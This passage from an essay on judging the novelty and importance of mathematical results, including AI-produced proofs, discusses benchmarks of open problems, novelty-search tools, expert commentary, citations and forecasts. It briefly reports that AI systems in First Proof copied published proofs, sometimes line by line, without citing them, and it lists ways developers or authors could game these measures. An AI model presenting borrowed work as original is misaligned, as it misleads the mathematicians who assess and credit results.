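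**Developers can concentrate their attempts on the listed problems.** If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a listed problem in one attempt, 100 independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance. At $300 each, the attempts cost $30,000, a small sum for a large AI company. If one succeeds, the company could truthfully announce that its model had solved a problem that experts had chosen for its importance.

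Effort aimed at the listed problems is good for mathematics because it produces theorems that people wanted, whereas training a model on the questions of an ordinary test only raises its score. Bloom hopes the lists will steer AI towards questions that interest mathematicians. But this targeted effort makes success on the list weaker evidence of performance on other problems, since a company that has solved 17 listed problems with enormous effort may do much worse on the next 17 that someone brings to it. Fixed budgets like Epoch AI's help, provided that people quote the score from the official run.

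A company could cheat more directly by solving a problem in private and then nominating it as open. First Proof's contributors do something similar without hiding it, to make sure an answer exists. The rules for FrontierMath: Open Problems make this kind of cheating harder by requiring that mathematicians have already made serious attempts at a problem, but a developer could still solve such a problem in private before nominating it.

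Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to pose good questions, for which Erdős was as famous as for his theorems. They cite Litt, who often finds it much harder to formulate a crucial lemma than to prove it. Bessis made a similar complaint about definitions. A system could therefore solve all 68 conjectures without being able to choose what to work on next.

Choosing the problems in advance can help only for a limited time. Bloom's list lost a quarter of its problems in two months, and mathematicians will have to keep writing new ones. Once AI systems start choosing their own questions, humans may not have rated a question's importance before work on it began, and someone will have to judge the question and the answer together.

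## What evidence of importance can be gathered after a result appears?

Most results don't answer a question whose importance somebody rated in advance. For instance, a mathematician may prove a useful lemma on the way to something else. To judge its importance, readers can search for earlier versions of the result, ask experts to study it, wait to see who uses it, or forecast how much use it will get.

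### Searching for earlier work

A quick test of a theorem's novelty is to check whether it is already in Mathlib. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) explains why this test would count too many theorems as new. Mathlib leaves out many facts that Lean's automatic routines can prove in seconds, and it covers only part of published mathematics.

Porto built a program called AViD that takes a paper's source file, has a language model translate each theorem into Lean, and then works through these questions:

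1. Can any of six automatic routines prove the theorem? Five of them get 10 seconds each and the last gets 30. If one succeeds, the theorem counts as trivial.
2. Is the theorem in Mathlib? AViD uses a search engine, and if that finds nothing, Lean spends 15 seconds looking for an existing theorem that settles the matter.
3. If Mathlib has the theorem, is the proof new?
4. If Mathlib doesn't have it, is it in the published literature? AViD looks for similar statements in two large indexes, and an LLM judge decides whether each one is equivalent, more general, more specialised or different.

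To compare two proofs, AViD lists the earlier results that each one uses, leaving out Lean's routine machinery. If the lists are A and B, the distance between the proofs is

$$d = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, which gives a distance of 0.72. AViD treats proofs more than 0.5 apart as different. But when Porto tried Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, both translations cited the same Mathlib theorem. The measure compares Lean files, which may not preserve the proofs' ideas. An author could exploit this by swapping different lemmas into a known proof.

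The check for trivial theorems gave the right answer for all 22 test theorems that had a clear one, but it would still be easy to get around. For example, the list of Goldbach cases up to 2,000 would probably pass if the routines ran out of time.

Porto tested the search on papers withdrawn from arXiv because somebody else had already proved the result. The language model produced faithful translations of four of these papers, and AViD didn't identify any of them as duplicates, probably because the earlier work wasn't in the indexes. In a larger set of 26 withdrawn papers, 12 named the work they had duplicated, and Porto couldn't find any of those 12 works in either index, even by name. Most of the duplicated work dated from before 1991, including a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928.

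Four papers are far too few to measure AViD's accuracy. The missing sources are more informative, because a better judge won't help if the search never finds the relevant paper. AViD's early errors were instead false matches. It matched three papers to themselves and classed a 2012 paper as already known because of one from 2018. Porto fixed both faults.

*Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the two indexes, TheoremSearch, which cost about $6,000 to build. A language model wrote a short description in plain English of each of 9.2 million theorems, nearly all from arXiv, and the search compares these descriptions instead of formulas. To test it, three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems they knew from memory. TheoremSearch had the right theorem among its top 20 results 45 per cent of the time, compared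 with 27 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 per cent for ChatGPT 5.2.

The other index, *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers older work. It contains 8.07 million statements extracted from textbooks and from 435,000 journal papers published since 1826. It also includes the definitions that each statement depends on, since a theorem about "such a space" means little by itself.

These tools are a clear improvement, but a failed search is still weak evidence of novelty. Suppose that a result has a 30 per cent chance of being old, roughly the share for AI solutions to Erdős problems that at first looked new, and that the index contains every earlier result. If a search would find the earlier version 45 per cent of the time and finds nothing, the chance that the result is old is still

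$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.55}{0.3 \times 0.55 + 0.7} \approx 0.19.$$

Authors can make a literature search more likely to miss a known theorem by describing it in unusual terms. A search of published work also can't find ideas taken from someone's unpublished drafts. Even when a statement is new, its proof may come from earlier work. Porto notes that in First Proof's second round, AI systems solved several problems by translating a published proof, sometimes keeping its notation line by line, without citing it.

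### Nine mathematicians on one proof

Nine mathematicians studied OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and commented on it separately. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) begins with a version of the proof shortened to a few pages. Will Sawin had noticed that the construction needed only one prime number where the model had used many.

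The comments explain why people had missed the construction. Erdős used a square grid, whose points correspond to complex numbers with whole-number parts. These belong to a number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose a different number field and take more and more points from it. Sawin shows that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid for any field, so nobody had a reason to think the field mattered. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used a sequence of larger and larger fields.

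Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to find a counterexample using number fields. He thought of letting the fields grow in this way, but found the idea "very scary" and made no progress. Thomas Bloom adds that most people who worked on the problem were probably trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine people who studied the model's proof could have found the counterexample in about the same time, if someone had asked them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Liu reports that within days Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This fits Wood's view that the hard part was deciding what to try.

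Tim Gowers suggests a way to measure the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, which takes only one bit, though a surprising one. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short. He thinks it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances, which introduced unexpected tools that went on to solve many other problems. He calls this wild speculation, but it separates a proof's difficulty from the fame of the problem.

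Bloom asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory bears on such questions much more than people had thought. But it provides no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin describes serious obstacles to using the same method on two related problems. Wood points out that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work, and that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

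A score of nine out of ten would include none of these reasons. Other mathematicians can check them, for instance by looking up the missing references or trying to get past Sawin's obstacles. They can also see that the comments are about different things, so Gowers, who would have recommended the paper to the *Annals*, and Bloom, who thinks mathematicians learn little about geometry from it, can both be right.

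OpenAI approached the nine, so they were not completely independent. Wood and Arul Shankar hadn't heard of the problem before, and Gowers says he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Another company could ask 30 experts and publish only the nine most favourable replies, so companies should tell readers who else they asked.

This kind of assessment also depends on experts' patience. Victor Wang remarks that people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been a bit longer. In August, Levent Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that Claude produced under his direction. It answers a 1947 question about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Other mathematicians formalised the proof in Lean and wrote an exposition. Liu reports that experts were still scrutinising the proof in November.

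### Later use

Mathematicians soon improved the unit distance result. The simplified proof gives an explicit exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In the same month, Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and by June *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) had refined such bounds further.

Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) also cites the disproof. But he had done most of the work between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck, and he released it because the disproof had revived interest in the problem. Both papers count equally toward the disproof's citations, although Sawin used the new method and Senger's paper mainly shows that people were paying attention.

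Counting how often other proofs use a theorem has a similar weakness. Porto cites an analysis of Mathlib in which the fact that everything equals itself has 69,580 uses, the second most of any entry, while the Chinese remainder theorem isn't in the top hundred. Gangloff likewise found that counting later uses barely improves predictions of which theorems mathematicians single out.

Early information can predict citations fairly well over short periods. *Bibliometrics of systematic reviews* describes how Lokker and colleagues studied 1,261 clinical articles. Using only data available within three weeks of publication, they explained 60 per cent of the variation in citations after two years.

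Papers that are rarely cited at first also tend to stay rarely cited. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of later becoming a "sleeping beauty", a paper that many people suddenly start to cite. An older estimate, quoted in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, is that 1.3 in 10,000 papers are neglected at first and highly cited later.

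These figures can make late recognition seem less important than it is. In an invented example, 8,000 of 10,000 papers get few early citations, and 1 in 1,000 of those becomes a classic, compared with 1 in 100 of the other 2,000. That makes 8 late classics and 20 early ones. A committee that looked only at early citations would miss more than a quarter of the classics, even though it would almost always be right in predicting that a particular paper with few early citations won't become one.

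The estimates also depend on where researchers draw the line. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided drawing one. They gave each of 22 million papers a score,

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year t after publication, $t_m$ is the year with the most citations, and $\ell_t$ is the height in year t of a straight line drawn from the first year's count to the peak. A paper with no citations for 20 years and then 50 in one year scores 475, which would put it among the top 1,000. With 5 citations in each of those 20 years, it would score only 85.5.

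Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance doesn't seem to explain the high scores. When they reshuffled the citations between physics papers, keeping their order in time, the highest score was 30. With the real citations, one paper scored 1,722.

Mathematics was among the fields that produced the most sleeping beauties. For about 80 per cent of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with many variables, rose sharply only around 2002. Even excellent referees in an author's own field might not have foreseen such uses.

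Early citations are also the easiest to fake, since a citation ring can supply them in a year or two. Keeping up the deception for decades would take much more work. This is one advantage of awards that look back ten years or more, such as the NeurIPS Test of Time award. The committee can see what happened after a paper was published, and the paper's authors couldn't have known ten years earlier whom they would need to impress.

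However, a conference usually gives such an award to one of its own papers, so it can't correct a mistaken rejection. Ten years may also be too short. Each of the 15 papers with the highest scores in Ke and colleagues' study received few citations for at least 46 years. Waiting doesn't guarantee good judgement either. António Egas Moniz received a Nobel Prize in 1949 for the lobotomy, which he had introduced in 1935 and doctors later abandoned.

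### Forecasts and later rewards

A forecast of citations could be available much sooner than the citations themselves. In *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues asked ten editors at the medical journal *The BMJ* to predict citations for 530 manuscripts. The editors chose from four categories: none, below the journal's average, around it, or above it. Individual editors picked the right category between 31 and 54 per cent of the time. Their kappa scores, which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.02 to 0.27.

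This is a poor result, because 57 per cent of the published papers had below-average citations. An editor who always answered "below average" could have beaten all ten, unless many of those papers had no citations and so belonged in the lowest category. The Scholarly Kitchen (2022) reports that the editors did no better as a group.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found only a weak link between referees' recommendations and the citations of published papers, and quotes a correlation of 0.14 from another study. It also mentions a chemistry journal whose decisions to accept or reject papers were much more closely related to later citations.

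Gordon, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints*, had more success. They asked 49 people, most with a background in social science, to forecast what would happen to 400 widely discussed preprints within a year of their release. About 11 people assessed each preprint. The correlation between the average forecast and the actual citation ranking was 0.75, and it was 0.69 for the 247 preprints that no journal had yet published.

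The same people did much worse at predicting whether a journal would publish those 247 preprints. They were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always answering "yes".

The forecasters had an advantage over the editors because they could already see some of the citations. They made their predictions in October and November 2020 about preprints released between January and August. Gordon and colleagues found no clear sign that forecasts were more accurate for older preprints, but even the newest had been public for about two months. The two studies also measured success differently, so the gap between their results doesn't show that social scientists are better at this than medical editors.

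These forecasts were cheap, with prizes of $90 for every ten preprints, or $9 per preprint. But Gordon and colleagues awarded the prizes before anyone knew the outcomes, using a formula that estimated each person's accuracy from everyone's answers. Within a batch of ten preprints, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy rankings was only about 0.16. A forecaster who wanted the money might have done well by guessing what others would say.

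Forecasts also share the faults of whatever they predict. A good forecaster who knew about a citation ring would correctly predict many citations for its papers. If funders relied on the forecasts, a high forecast could help make itself true by bringing the paper more readers. Gordon and colleagues also asked how useful each preprint would be against the pandemic. The answers had a correlation of 0.50 with citation rank, but nobody checked them against actual usefulness, which matters more. *HindSight* had the same problem because it scored AI-written ideas by the citations of similar papers.

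Erdős's prizes were judgements made in advance. He offered $300 for resolving the unit distance conjecture in 1982, and by 1995 he was offering $500. Bloom points out that Erdős made it clear a disproof would qualify. But a prize like this requires someone to think of the question first.

A funder could instead wait until a result has proved useful and then pay for it. Suppose the reward is $10,000. A trivial theorem with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming useful would be worth one cent to its author on average, while a theorem with a 1 per cent chance would be worth $100. Producing trivial theorems in bulk would therefore earn very little.

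Waiting for the reward would be harder on a doctoral student than on a large AI company. An investor could pay the student earlier in return for a share of the reward, but would need a good forecast of how large it will be. The funder would also have to decide what counts as useful. If it counted later proofs that cite the theorem, an AI system could write those proofs itself. Authors could lobby the members of a committee if the funder used one instead.

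The table compares the four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Delay | Cost | Easiest way to game it | Importance it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Minutes or hours | About $6,000 to build an index like TheoremSearch, then little per search | Restate a known theorem in unusual terms | Significance, and new ideas in the proof of a known theorem |
| Independent experts | Days for a short proof, months for a long one | Many hours of scarce expert time | Ask many experts and publish only the favourable comments | Uses in fields the experts don't know |
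| Later use and awards | Years for citations, ten years or more for awards | Little money, but a long wait | Trade citations, or write papers that use one's own result | Results that find a use only after several decades |
| Forecasts and later rewards | Weeks for a forecast, years for a reward | About $9 per preprint for forecasts; the full reward for useful results | Inflate the measure that people forecast or that the funder pays for | Unexpected uses, and understanding that no count records |
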